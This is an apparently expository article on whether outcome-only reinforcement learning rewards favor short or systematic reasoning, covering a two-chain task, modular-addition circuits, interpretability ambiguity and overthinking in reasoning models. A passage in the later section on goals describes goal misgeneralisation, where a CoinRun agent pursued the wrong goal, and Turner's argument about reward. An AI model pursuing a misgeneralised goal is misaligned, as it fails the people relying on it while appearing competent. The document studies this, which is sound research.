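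Neither of these studies shows a preference for short solutions. In Huang and colleagues' setting, a problem with L operations has a solution with exactly L steps. They also assume that applying the operations in a different order, or repeating some, almost never leads to the same final state. A right answer is then strong evidence that the model followed the intended steps, so there is no slower successful method for training to avoid. In their reply to this work, Ran-Milo and colleagues similarly describe it as a problem with a single chain, whereas their own task has several solutions that differ in efficiency. Huang and colleagues do allow a less restricted range of difficulties and follow the whole course of training, including its plateaus.

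### Does training favor short solutions or reliable ones?

Ran-Milo and colleagues interpret Theorem 2 as an implicit bias toward efficient reasoning. But on the two-chain task, the shortest route is also the most reliable, and the number of steps matters in the proof only because it affects the risk of a jump.

When a longer route is safer, the same mechanism would favor it. Suppose a direct route takes three steps with a 10% risk of a jump on each, and a detour takes ten steps with a 2% risk on each. If a jump again leaves a 1/2 chance of success, the direct route succeeds 86% of the time and the detour 91%, so policy gradient would push toward the detour. Checking steps can also make longer solutions safer in mathematics, so the theorem gives no general reason to expect short solutions there.

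The assumptions about the starting model also limit the conclusion. The small-model experiments largely answer the concern that assuming a forward preference builds in the result, since those models began with nearly equal probabilities for all tokens and still learned to move forward. The requirement that the model sometimes switches chains is harder to drop, because it excludes models that already solve the task reliably by wandering. A pretrained language model that reaches right answers with a lot of unnecessary checking may be closer to these excluded models than to those the theorem covers.

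Token limits also helped exclude long solutions in the experiments. For runs with a single chain length, the appendix gives a maximum of n + 1 new tokens. The authors mention this limit right after describing their tests and do not specify whether it also applied during training. If it did, a model trained on 12-vertex chains had 13 tokens for a route of up to 11 steps. A route from the first vertex left room for only one backward step, which uses two tokens, one to go back and one to return.

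Such a limit would have mattered most early in training. With 12 vertices per chain, the vocabulary has 24 vertices and 576 possible edges, and only two of these 600 tokens end the walk. An untrained model that picks tokens at random needs 300 tokens on average to finish, and it finishes within 13 only about 4% of the time. Under the limit, a model could therefore raise its reward by finishing sooner. This objection is weaker for the run with starts at most four steps from the end. A similar limit would leave room for several detours in that run, and the model still learned the direct route.

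Another difficulty is that the tests of the small models used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable token. A model that steps forward with probability 0.6 and backward with probability 0.4 wanders when it samples its steps, but under greedy decoding it would go straight to the end and count as a direct traversal. With the two probabilities reversed, it would go back and forth until it ran out of tokens and count as a failure. The results therefore cannot include a successful random walk of this kind. Theorem 2 does not have this weakness, because it bounds the probability of each sampled step.

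Qwen's training cut off solutions at 1,024 tokens. The paper reproduces one of Qwen's solutions to a problem with 14 dependencies. The solution takes about 25 short lines, or several hundred tokens by a rough count. The limit left room for some repetition, but a solution ten times as long would have been cut off and earned no reward.

The most direct evidence about Qwen's method comes from a version of the equation task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. The authors expected an efficient solution to trace the dependencies back from the target to a known value, then compute forward. Another language model, GPT-5.1, reviewed 100 correct solutions from the trained model and judged that 98 followed this procedure.

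This shows that the correct solutions were systematic, but it is weaker evidence that they were short. The instructions to GPT-5.1 described the procedure and did not mention length, so a solution that computed every value three times could still pass. The sample also contained only correct solutions. The authors note that computing the values without first finding the chain seems far more difficult, so correct solutions might follow the procedure whatever training favored. They do not report the solutions' lengths or a comparison with Qwen before training, so it is unclear how much of the method came from training.

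Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that their task is far simpler than open-ended reasoning, that their proofs cover only single-layer linear models, and that Theorem 3 applies only within their family of training sets. They present the language-model experiments as "evidence for the relevance of our mechanism" rather than a full account of reinforcement learning in such models. Their main reply to the theoretical limits is that the same pattern appeared in experiments without most of the simplifying assumptions. This is convincing for the role of easy examples, which made a large difference in every model they tested. A more direct test of efficiency would start from a model that already answers reliably but takes unnecessary steps, give it a high token limit, and measure the length of its sampled solutions before and after training.

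## Does a training objective determine the algorithm inside a model?

A reward can leave the choice of method open at three points:

- From reward to answers: two policies with the same expected reward can make their mistakes on different prompts, and can behave differently on prompts outside the training set.
- From answers to written steps: two policies that give the same answers can write out different reasoning algorithms.
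- From written steps to internal computation: two networks that write the same steps can compute each step differently.

The two-chain task shows only that models can give almost the same answers while writing different steps. The difference between direct and wandering models is visible in the vertices they write.

Written steps are unusually informative on this task because a network cannot solve it in general without them. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that no fixed-depth transformer can solve the task for every chain length if it must answer in a single step. For any given depth, there is some chain length and mix of starting vertices at which the single-step reward stays below 1 by a fixed margin. The proof assumes limited-precision weights and a widely believed conjecture about the power of shallow circuits. It extends to any fixed number of written steps, so longer chains need longer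 trajectories.

Each written step still requires a computation inside the network, and more than one set of weights can carry it out. In the paper's linear model, for example, doubling every attention weight and halving every value weight leaves all outputs unchanged, though few people would call the result a new algorithm. It is harder to find out whether networks with matching outputs differ in more substantial ways.

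### What a system computes and how

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representation and procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. One of his examples was a cash register, which adds prices. The rules of addition are the same in any notation, but a register that works with Roman numerals needs a different procedure from one that works with Arabic numerals.

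An outcome-only reward specifies what to compute. The reasoning algorithm in the model's text and the internal algorithm in its network both belong to Marr's algorithmic level, which describes how the computation is done.

Sorting a list of numbers is a simple test case. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order, and stops after a pass without swaps. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest number in the unsorted part of the list and moves it to the front of that part. All three always return a correctly sorted list, so they earn the same reward if it depends only on correct output. They can still make very different numbers of comparisons on a list of 1,000 numbers.

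| Method | Worst case | List already in order |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 499,500 | 999 |
| Selection sort | 499,500 | 499,500 |
| Merge sort | 8,977 | 4,932 |

Suppose a correct list earns a reward of 1, minus one millionth for each comparison. In the worst case, merge sort earns about 0.991 and bubble sort about 0.5. On lists that are already sorted, merge sort earns 0.995 and bubble sort 0.999. The same penalty can therefore favor either method, depending on the data.

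In the worst case, bubble sort and selection sort make the same number of comparisons. Penalizing swaps as well would distinguish them, since on a list of 1,000 items bubble sort can need 499,500 swaps and selection sort never needs more than 999. But no penalty on operation counts would distinguish a merge sort that starts with the left half from one that starts with the right half, because both perform exactly the same number of operations.

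### Two ways to add on a circle

The best-known evidence about internal algorithms comes from modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The networks output the answer directly, with no written steps, so any difference in method had to be internal.

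Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. An earlier analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a similar network adds the two angles, much as one adds hours on a dial. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. It has to multiply coordinates, because

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and attention can perform such multiplications.

The alternative, called the Pizza algorithm, takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle, so the network can determine the sum from the slice that contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which a transformer's ordinary layers compute easily.

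The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, which are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by combining several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of inputs, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%.

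To see what decides between the two algorithms, the researchers varied the networks' attention from fixed and uniform to that of a standard transformer. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn Pizza, while those with mostly standard attention tended to learn Clock. Wider networks needed more standard attention before they tended towards Clock. The task stayed the same, and every network in the comparison reached 100% validation accuracy.

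The researchers told the algorithms apart by measuring how small changes to each input affected the output. In the Pizza algorithm, both inputs have the same effect. This symmetry measured 99.37% for a typical Pizza network and 33.36% for a typical Clock network. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did only 6% to 12% of the accurate networks with two to four layers.

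### Were these really different algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm rather than distinct algorithms. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the overlap between these sets identifies the right one.

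McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue. Their account fits transformers and simpler networks of one to four layers. The networks can still differ in their frequencies, which determine how the numbers are spaced around each circle.

Some of the same researchers went further in a follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network released with the 2023 study, looked at groups of neurons together instead of one at a time, and found the same flat disc of midpoints in both. Statistics from hundreds of newly trained networks also showed that the two architectures are nearly identical in this respect. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but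 does not arise naturally in training.

One architecture formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring). It received the two numbers side by side, without first adding or mixing their representations. The authors count the torus as part of the same family because the disc is a flattened projection of it.

These results make modular addition a weaker example of networks learning sharply different algorithms. The networks still differ, some in their frequencies and others in the shape of their representations. Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

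### Identifying the algorithm in a trained network

The evidence may also fit several descriptions of a single network. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behavior on its own, and then interpret what its components do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this method leads to a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

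They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates. They also worked in reverse, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate results. Two different candidates each had perfect matches, 159 in total. Intervening on the matching neurons had exactly the effects expected if the network were running the candidate algorithm.

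The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behavior and helps people control it. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

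Different circuits may still implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and some tokens were more common than others. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs on equally common tokens. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

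To check their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. In six of them, direct tests confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the circuit method detected the difference. The method's negative result on copying is therefore informative, although the tests could have missed differences in token positions or in features within a component.

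Other evidence suggests that one model can use several mechanisms for a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task sometimes reproduce the model's behavior poorly on another. If a model does use several mechanisms for a task, looking for a single algorithm may be a mistake.

Interventions inside a network can answer some narrower questions. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two systems with identical input–output behavior at a fixed delay, one whose units feed back into each other and one in which signals travel along a simple chain. No number of input–output tests at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct system after about 17 trials.

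The same study trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate. The researchers then copied the activity of some hidden units from a run on one input into a run on another, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the output follow the copied activity more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

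He and colleagues found similar differences in language models. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest set of attention heads sufficient for the task had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the smaller and larger models. This is good evidence that equal accuracy does not determine where a computation takes place. It is weaker evidence of different algorithms, because three heads in one model may split the same computation that two heads perform in another.

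Better methods may also reduce the ambiguity. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) breaks a network's weights down into simpler components. Two decompositions of the same small language model, begun from different random starting points, were highly similar, though this check covered only two prompts.

### Why separate training runs often agree

Even if a reward allows many internal algorithms, training might nearly always find the same one. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) offers some of the best evidence for this. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers, with different random seeds, to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common. But in each network, 3 of the 64 dimensions of internal activity were enough for full accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy to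 chance.

These three-dimensional cores pointed in almost unrelated directions but carried nearly the same information, with correlations of about 0.99. Their dynamics also matched those of the random process. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly reports that networks from different seeds learn the same features, apart from a rotation between them.

Schiffman also examined six language models from four families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction of internal activity controlled whether the model used a singular or plural verb. Flipping that direction reversed the choice, including when the models generated text freely.

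There is less agreement about the individual parts of a model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention heads that attend to the previous token develop on a very regular schedule across seeds, but in different positions in the model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of small language models and searched for matching heads. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth.

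Another reason to expect convergence is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to represent simple functions rather than complicated ones that fit the training data equally well. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) found that random parameter settings produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. This bias narrows the choice of answers on new inputs, but it does not directly narrow the choice between algorithms that compute the same function, such as bubble sort and merge sort.

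Weight decay, which is often used in training to continually shrink the weights, can even make a model's internal computation more elaborate. In Schiffman's experiments on modular addition, networks that kept training with weight decay after solving the task spread the same calculation over more and more rotations, and their cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. When he turned weight decay off after the networks had solved the task, the cores stayed compact.

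Weight decay penalizes squared size, so it favors a redundant solution that uses several weaker rotations instead of one strong one. Suppose the right answer needs a total signal of 1, which any of several equally good rotations can supply. One rotation of strength 1 has a squared size of 1. Four rotations of strength 1/4 supply the same total, but their squared sizes add up to only 4 × 1/16 = 1/4.

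### What agreement between runs would show

If training runs that differ only in their random seed all learn the same algorithm, then the objective, data, architecture and optimiser together determine it. To show that the objective alone determines the algorithm, an experiment would have to vary the other three and still get the same result.

Experiments that vary the architecture, optimiser or training data often find differences in what models learn. Networks that receive two numbers side by side form a torus, while networks that first add the numbers' representations form a disc. Bali and colleagues found that copies of a model agreed substantially more when they replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient. On the two-chain task, the starting points in the training data determine whether a model learns a usable method.

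Schiffman's six language models come closer to the required test because they differ in architecture, training text and how they split text into tokens. But they all learned from large amounts of English, in which verbs agree with their subjects, so the grammar of the data may explain the similarity at least as well as the objective does.

In one recently proven case, the training setup as a whole leads to a particular internal algorithm. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that explores a hidden tree and gets a reward only when it finds the goal. Through policy gradient training, the model learns depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end and then backs up to try the next. One attention head tracks the branches already tried, and another detects dead ends and triggers a step back. After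 training on trees one and two levels deep, the model also succeeds on deeper ones.

The result relies on a simplified two-head architecture and on training with the shallower trees first. It also depends on a rule that ends an attempt without reward as soon as the model repeats an action at the same node, so the model cannot wander back and forth and still succeed. The two-chain task has no such rule.

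### From algorithms to goals

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. One example is a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Versions that differed only in their random seed had similar accuracy on familiar kinds of images, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

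In a related failure called goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in a small share of training levels made the failure much less common.

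Alex Turner makes a more general argument in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In policy gradient training, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions, and those computations need not represent the reward. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. This may strengthen the robot's habit of noticing trash and picking it up without giving it any interest in the button. A model that understands its own training might still come to aim at reward, but the use of a reward in training would not be enough to explain why.

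Inefficient reasoning can arise in a similar way to goal misgeneralisation. In both cases, two solutions earn almost the same reward, so the rest of the training setup helps determine which one the model learns.

The consequences are different, though. A wandering solver wastes computing time, but it still pursues the right answer and usually reaches it, on new prompts as well as familiar ones. An agent that has learned to run to the right fails at its task when the coin is somewhere else. Long reasoning alone therefore does not show that a model has learned the wrong goal.

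Wasted steps are also easier to detect and correct than an unintended goal. Engineers can measure the length of a trajectory during training and penalize it. In the original CoinRun levels, however, both goals lead to the same successful actions, so no reward based on those actions can separate them, and the researchers had to change the levels to do so.

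## Long and repetitive reasoning in trained models, and its causes

On the two-chain task, a model can wander for a million steps and still earn almost the full reward. Real reasoning models also generate many tokens they do not seem to need. Chen and colleagues named this overthinking in 2024, using small arithmetic problems (described in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Later studies measure it on harder problems and in newer models, and point to several causes, one of which is a reward that ignores length.

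### Overthinking, repeated checking and aimless exploration

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. To measure it, researchers cut a trajectory off at many points, make the model answer immediately each time, and find the earliest cut at which it answers correctly. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, where the final answer is still right, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one. An outcome-only reward gives verbose overthinking the same score as stopping early with the right answer, but gives harmful overthinking a lower one.

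Repeated checking means verifying or restating an answer the model has already written. Researchers can measure it by counting how often the answer recurs, or how many tokens follow the first complete answer.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives a test for aimless exploration. An exploration is systematic if every move is allowed, it reaches a solution, and every state it visits is necessary. A state is unnecessary if cutting it, alone or with others, leaves a valid path with as many solutions and dead ends. In a maze, entering a blind corridor once is necessary if it rules that corridor out, but entering it again is not. By this test, a random walk on the two-chain task is aimless, because every backward step can be cut along with the forward step that repeats it.

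### Tokens after the right answer

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and programming problems. They generated 16 trajectories per question, cut each one about every 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak. The share ranged from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 9 percentage points below the peak.

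Chance probably accounts for part of that drop. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% at every cut. The probability that all 16 answers from a given cut are right is then 0.19. An average trajectory has about 8,300 tokens and around 30 cuts, so at least one cut will almost certainly score 100%. Accuracy would then appear to drop by about 10 points from that cut, even though the extra reasoning did no harm. The definition also counts a trajectory as 100% overthinking if the model never answers correctly from any cut, because its accuracy is at its maximum, zero, from the start.

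Zhai and colleagues avoid the second problem by including only trajectories with correct answers. In four models on two mathematics benchmarks, 61% to 93% of the reasoning steps came after the model could already answer. The share was lower on harder problems, but still 46% to 85% on the hardest level of one benchmark. When GPT-4o mini answered from the same partial reasoning instead, the shares fell to between 31% and 60%, so some of the apparently redundant steps contained information that GPT-4o mini needed.

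*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a third measure, the share of reasoning tokens that come after a model's answer first matches its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Across five models, this share was 41% to 52%.

*HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark from Fudan University and Tencent, compares more recent models on 195 logic problems in Chinese. Each problem has several sub-questions, and a model must answer all of them correctly. Every model ran at its highest reasoning setting.

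| Model | Problems solved | Median tokens, all problems | Median tokens when right, hardest third | Median tokens when wrong, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 22,300 | 31,900 | 18,600 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 16,100 | 73,400 | 9,500 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 24,300 | 43,000 | 30,600 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 20,000 | 33,200 | 25,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 39,600 | 61,600 | 41,400 |
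| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 52,700 | 63,700 | 67,800 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 15,200 | 11,900 | 26,400 |

The two most accurate models used less than half as many tokens as GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 often recalculated results and rewrote whole answers. After their first complete draft, they generated an estimated average of 6,400 and 6,800 more tokens respectively, about nine times as many as Kimi K3. In 99 of its 585 runs, GLM-5.3 reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a usable answer. An outcome-only reward would score those runs as failures, as it would any run that a token cap cut off before it finished.

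### Length and accuracy on the same problem

Hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, so comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers across different problems can mislead. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,204 tokens for right answers on a mathematics benchmark and 10,436 for wrong ones. Some of that difference may reflect the difficulty of the problems.

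To remove this effect, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, generated 20 responses to each question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The gap in accuracy was largest for a 49-billion-parameter Nvidia model. On three mathematics contests, its shortest responses were right 63.4% of the time, random ones 47.7%, and the longest 28.9%. For an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 83.3%, 78.2% and 58.9%.

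A response may be long because the model chose a bad approach and kept trying to make it work, so these results do not show that stopping the model earlier would make it more accurate.

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), accuracy neither rose nor fell steadily with length, although the shortest sampled response was right for over 60% of questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds that length matters mainly on questions that a model solves only some of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest for responses near or slightly below the average length of correct responses, and lower for much shorter or longer ones. On easy questions, accuracy was high at nearly every length, so they are the most similar to the two-chain task, where very different lengths earn almost the same reward.

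### Models that wander through solutions

Lu and colleagues asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a group of items that included duplicates. As the number of orderings grew, every model eventually found a smaller share of them. In another task, the models had to combine four numbers to make 24. QwQ-32B cycled through the same two attempts 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

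They also model a wanderer as a solver that searches a branching tree but sometimes overlooks a branch. If the tree has depth d and m solutions, and the solver keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each decision, then

success = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the solver succeeds more than 99.99% of the time at depth 10 but only 57% at depth 50. Tests on small problems can therefore make an unsystematic solver look reliable.

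This wandering differs from the random walk on the two-chain task, which takes a long time but almost always succeeds. Lu and colleagues' wanderer misses solutions, so it loses reward on hard problems. Its failures suggest that the model has not learned to search well, not that the reward treats good and bad searches alike. A trajectory that contains repeated attempts but still ends in a right answer is closer to the two-chain case.

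### Drift under a reward that ignores length

Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on easy problems, and its policy loss fell to zero when accuracy reached 100%. The advantages were then all zero, so the model could keep any unnecessary steps it still took.

Other evidence suggests unnecessary checking can also increase while a model is still improving. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and rewarded only correctness and format. As accuracy rose, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the right answer first appeared. Correct responses also repeated their answer more often than incorrect responses to the same prompt. Wei and colleagues attribute the increase to GRPO giving needless checks the same advantage as the reasoning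 that found the answer.

That explanation cannot be complete. If checking a correct answer never changes it, checking and stopping earn the same reward, so their updates cancel on average, as they did for the two-option learner in Williams's paper. This holds even if correct responses contain more checks than incorrect ones.

The frequency of useless checks would therefore rise or fall by chance, so a steady increase needs another cause. The checks may sometimes correct a mistake. Or useful checks before the answer may earn more reward, and reinforcing them may also make later checks more frequent because the same parameters govern both.

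Training can also shorten responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank a model's responses almost to nothing. The steady decline suggests that something was pushing the model toward short responses, rather than length drifting by chance.

### How the update rule can favor long wrong answers

The rule that turns rewards into updates can favor length even if the reward does not. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. For example, two wrong answers to the same prompt might be 25 and 700 tokens long, each with an advantage of −1. Each token in the short answer then gets a weight of −1/25, or −0.04, while each token in the long one gets −1/700, or about −0.0014.

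Suppose the two answers differ from their first token onward. The update then pushes down the short answer's first token 28 times as hard as the long answer's. If the two wrong answers were equally probable before the update, the long one is now more probable. When both answers are right, the short one gains more probability. The overall effect on length therefore depends on how often the model is right.

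Liu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared GRPO with a version that divides neither by length nor by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses grew longer under both versions as the reward rose, so the length division cannot explain all of the growth. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, but the changed version limited this growth. It also made wrong answers on benchmarks much shorter.

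Other studies find an effect in the same direction but differ on its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both its right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than one trained only on right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO, where contributions from right and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in a related method called GSPO.

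Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) can have a similar bias. PPO uses its second network to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward, and the final reward's influence is multiplied by a factor λ for each token further back. This λ is part of the estimation method and is separate from the discount factor γ. With the common setting λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives 0.6% of the signal that the last token receives.

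The weights for all tokens add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 when λ = 0.95. Dividing by the response length T gives an average signal of about

R / (T · (1 − λ))

where R is the final reward minus the network's last prediction. If R is −0.5, the average is −0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. Liu and colleagues found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the standard PPO objective does not include it.

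A smaller loss alone does not prove that training lengthens responses, because the update changes token probabilities and cannot adjust length directly. Training may lengthen responses more directly through the end token. When an answer is wrong, the end token receives the full penalty while most earlier tokens receive almost none, so the model mainly learns not to stop there.

Fatemi and colleagues also trained a small model with PPO on four problems that it never solved. Every response earned the same reward, −0.5, so the reward did not favor any response over another. Responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. The growth must have come from some other part of training.

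This bias cannot easily explain the late checks in Wei and colleagues' experiment, because those checks came after a right answer had appeared, and the division by length favors short answers among the right ones.

### When longer reasoning earns more reward

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reward for right answers can favor longer responses. The model's task is to find the parity of 50 bits, meaning whether a certain value occurs an odd or even number of times. In the first stage of training, a quarter of the examples worked through the bits one at a time, and the rest gave only the answer.

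After that stage, the model produced long responses about a quarter of the time. These were nearly always right, while its short responses were right half the time. When decoding always picked the most probable token, the model usually gave a short answer and did no better than chance. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%, and its responses grew from one token to 50.

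In this task, the reward selects for long responses even though it doesn't measure length, and their share can grow quickly. Out of 1,000 responses, about 250 are long and correct, and about 375 are short and correct. If the model then trains only on the correct responses and copies their proportions, the share of long responses rises from 25% to 40%. Two more rounds bring it to 57% and then 73%.

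Claude Opus 5 shows a similar pattern on the hardest *HyperLogic* problems, where its right answers took a median of 73,400 tokens and its wrong ones 9,500. This is weaker evidence than the parity experiment because it does not compare answers to the same problem. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions need longer reasoning, but that shorter responses to the same question do better.

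Reasoning can still grow longer than accuracy requires. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained with standard GRPO averaged 12,885 tokens on the 2024 AIME and solved 41.0% of the problems. When trained with a reward that also took length into account, the model averaged 8,760 tokens and solved 44.0%.

### Long reasoning in the earlier training data

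Some of these habits exist before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already produced phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" when Liu and colleagues gave it 500 mathematics questions. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Hassid and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training data affects reasoning length. They fine-tuned two models on the same questions, using either the shortest or the longest of several worked solutions. Models trained on the long solutions reasoned for longer but did not perform significantly better, while those trained on the short solutions reasoned more briefly and performed better. The fine-tuning used no reward, so the difference came from the examples.

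### When every extra step adds reward

In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied recommendation systems in a case where a reward does grow with length. They trained a model to lead a user toward a target item, such as a comedy film, through a path of up to ten recommendations. The three rewards they tried measured the simulated user's acceptance of the recommended items, interest in the target, and ranking of the target.

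With each reward, the paths grew toward the maximum length within a few hundred updates and became nearly identical for all users. Hou and colleagues found that each additional item raised the reward on average. They call the result the length shortcut. If each item adds 0.1 on average, a path of three items gets an average reward of 0.3 and a path of ten gets 1. Adding items is easier to learn than choosing good ones, so the model learns it first. They prove that the probability of stopping falls toward zero in a simplified version of the problem. When they subtracted the average gain per step from the reward, the paths had more reasonable lengths and better final performance.

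An outcome-only reward adds nothing for a second check of a right answer, so it provides no such push toward longer trajectories. Both situations can still produce them. But in the recommendation task, longer paths should appear in nearly every training run, while under an outcome-only reward the length should depend on the starting model, chance and the update rule. Reasoning on hard problems can resemble the recommendation task as long as each further step makes a right answer more likely.

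### Telling necessary search from waste

The two-chain task makes backtracking look worse than it is, because the prompt always shows the way forward. In a maze or a difficult proof, a solver may be unable to tell which path is right until it has tried some of them. In that case, it has to backtrack when it reaches a dead end.

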